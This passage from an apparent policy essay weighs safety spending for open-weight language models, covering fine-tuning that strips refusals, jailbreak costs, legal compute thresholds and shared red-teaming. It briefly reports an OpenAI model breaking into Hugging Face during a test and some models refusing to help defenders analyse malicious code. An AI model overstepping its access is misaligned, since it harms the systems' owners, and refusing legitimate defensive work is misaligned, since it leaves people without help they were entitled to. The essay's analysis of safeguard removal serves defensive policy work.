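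Weak incentives are a good explanation for the commercial cases. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2's coding results, which help to sell a model, and left the safety tests to others. Customers don't seem to mind. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. Safeguards can even drive customers away. When an OpenAI model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, the platform's staff first asked commercial American models to analyse the malicious code, but some refused, so the staff used a Chinese open-weight model. The Swiss project is the main exception, because it had little to sell and still let reviewers block a release.

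Some developers may also believe that safety training is wasted on open weights. The developers of Apertus come closest to this view. They write that limited capability is the main defence against malicious use of their models, and only about 16,000 of their 3.7 million fine-tuning examples teach refusal. Yet they added safety training in later stages. OpenAI's GPT-OSS family came first in the ranking by Li and colleagues, even though OpenAI knew that users could alter the models.

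Weak incentives probably best explain why some companies report nothing, and a lack of skills probably best explains the faults in Apertus. This judgement rests on a handful of cases, since developers rarely explain why they skipped a test. Price is still the most likely obstacle for very small teams.

### What changes once the weights are public

A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, block users, update its filters or withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy, and whoever has the copy can also fine-tune away the model's refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites a study in which researchers did this to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of compute, and another study that needed only about 100 examples.

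This changes what a developer gets for its spending. Let J be what it costs an attacker to find a prompt that defeats the safeguards, and S what it costs to remove the safety training. With public weights, the attacker can choose the cheaper method, so

cost of misuse = min(J, S)

FAR.AI estimated J at under $300 for some leading models and over $14,000 for others. On a hosted model, raising J from $300 to $14,000 makes misuse about 47 times as expensive. If the weights are public and S is $200, the same increase does not make misuse any more expensive.

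The $200 doesn't include the cost of running the model. At two bytes per parameter, Beam's weights take up about a terabyte, so running it takes 13 H100s, at $26 an hour. That price might deter a casual user but not an organized group. And only one person needs to remove the safeguards, because they can then share the altered model.

Safety training in open models still benefits ordinary users, who have no reason to strip it before asking about medication or a family crisis. For them, an open model that avoids flattery and false claims is as valuable as a hosted one. This protection is fragile, because most people use open models through products that other companies have built and often fine-tuned. Toh and Jain cite evidence that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety. *Apertus* (2025) warned that anyone deploying the first version should do extensive alignment and testing for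 their own purpose. That moves part of the cost to the deployer, which may be a small team.

Developers can adapt their spending to these limits. The Swiss developers made versions of each release candidate with the refusals removed, tested them, and gave outside evaluators access to them. Testing these versions shows what an attacker could get from the model, which an ordinary refusal test can't show. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, as Beam's developers did. An attacker would then have to teach the model that material, which takes more effort than removing a refusal. However, filtering may also remove knowledge that doctors or security researchers need.

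### The dispute over open weights

Toh and Jain conclude that the most capable models should not be available to download. They propose open weights for models used in teaching, registration for more capable ones, and access to frontier models only for vetted organizations. An independent body would assign each model to a tier. They argue mainly that a safety evaluation covers one version of a model, while a public release leads to many altered versions that nobody has tested.

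In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) accepts that users can strip safeguards and that developers can't recall a model. But he argues that an American ban would leave open models to Chinese developers, whose models would continue to spread. He wants the United States to develop safer open models and share its methods. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, also doubts that restricting American companies would keep capable models from malicious users elsewhere. He objects to a few companies controlling the most powerful systems.

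The disagreement depends partly on timing. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that gap holds, keeping American weights private mainly gives defenders about half a year. That helps with fixing software flaws but much less with biological threats, where defences can take years. An agreement that included Chinese developers could give defenders more time. Without one, the case for a purely American ban is weak.

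It also depends on whether anyone can build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Hedlin assumes that American researchers are well placed to do this, but he offers no evidence that a working method exists. Toh and Jain's argument also has a gap, because their plan needs governments to agree on who may use which model. Until someone solves one of these problems, the safest use of a limited budget is to measure what a model can do without its refusals before releasing it.

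### Which developers the law covers

Current laws target the largest training runs. California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarize their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

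The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model against attacks, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, even if the model is open-source. Below the threshold, an open-source licence exempts the developer from most technical documentation, but not from summarizing the training data. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds detail for models above the threshold. It calls for independent outside evaluation, with exceptions, such as when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator after searching for one.

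At the speed assumed for the standard example, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million GPU-hours and cost $14 million, and 10²⁶ cost $140 million. A small team or a mid-size developer with $3 million is far below both limits. Fine-tuning a larger model rarely changes this, because under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

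Even a very capable model can fall near or below the European limit of 10²⁵ operations. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters per token and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Reinforcement learning would have pushed the total past the limit only if its GPUs averaged more than about 12 per cent of their peak speed. Denain and Wu assume 1 to 20 per cent for such runs, so Beam could be on either side of the limit.

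The best argument for exempting small developers is that many safety costs are fixed. The first red-team set costs $11,580, which is 23 per cent of a small team's budget but 0.4 per cent of a mid-size developer's. Legal advice and paperwork would widen the gap. Strict rules could stop small groups from releasing models while barely affecting large companies. Small open projects also help others find safety problems. Ettinger and colleagues published Olmo 3's data and intermediate versions, which let outsiders trace the model's reasoning back to its training examples.

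The counterargument is that harm depends on what a model can do and who uses it, and a developer's size is a poor guide to either. A team with $50,000 can fine-tune a model that cost millions, keeping nearly all its abilities while damaging its safeguards. Revenue is a particularly bad measure. Z.ai's revenue of $105 million is well below California's $500 million threshold, but investors value the company at hundreds of times its revenue.

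A reasonable compromise would exempt small developers from expert review and outside evaluation but require them to publish a short statement of what they tested and what they didn't. Writing it might take a day, or $480 of staff time. Readers would then no longer have to guess whether a developer that reported no tests had run any. Larger companies should have to publish the statement too, since they have the least excuse for not doing so.

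### Public money and shared testing

Public funding already supports much of the open work. The US National Science Foundation provided about half of the $152 million award to Ai2, and SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster in California. But small teams pay very little for the compute behind most safety mechanisms, so grants for labels and staff time would help them more than extra GPU-hours.

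Hedlin proposes a much larger scheme, in which the US government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards for performance and safety, and would pay only on delivery. This would give companies the commercial incentive they now lack. The standards would have to cover how safe a model remains after fine-tuning, because otherwise the public could pay for refusals that a user can remove for $200.

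Shared testing would probably help small teams most. Suppose 20 teams used the same private set of 2,000 attacks. Without judging the responses, the set would cost $7,680, or $384 per team. Each team would still need its own model's responses judged, which costs about $260 using an AI judge with 400 human checks. Each team would therefore spend less than $650, compared with $11,580 for building a set alone. A testing body could run the attacks itself and keep them secret, as Gray Swan did with those from its 2025 contest.

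Sharing saves much less when experts have to judge the answers, because checking 500 of them costs $30,000 for every new model. Government institutes are most useful here, and open weights make their work easier. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but UK AISI and CAISI could run only selected tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. So far the institutes have concentrated on the most capable models, which makes sense for national security but leaves small developers to find their own experts.
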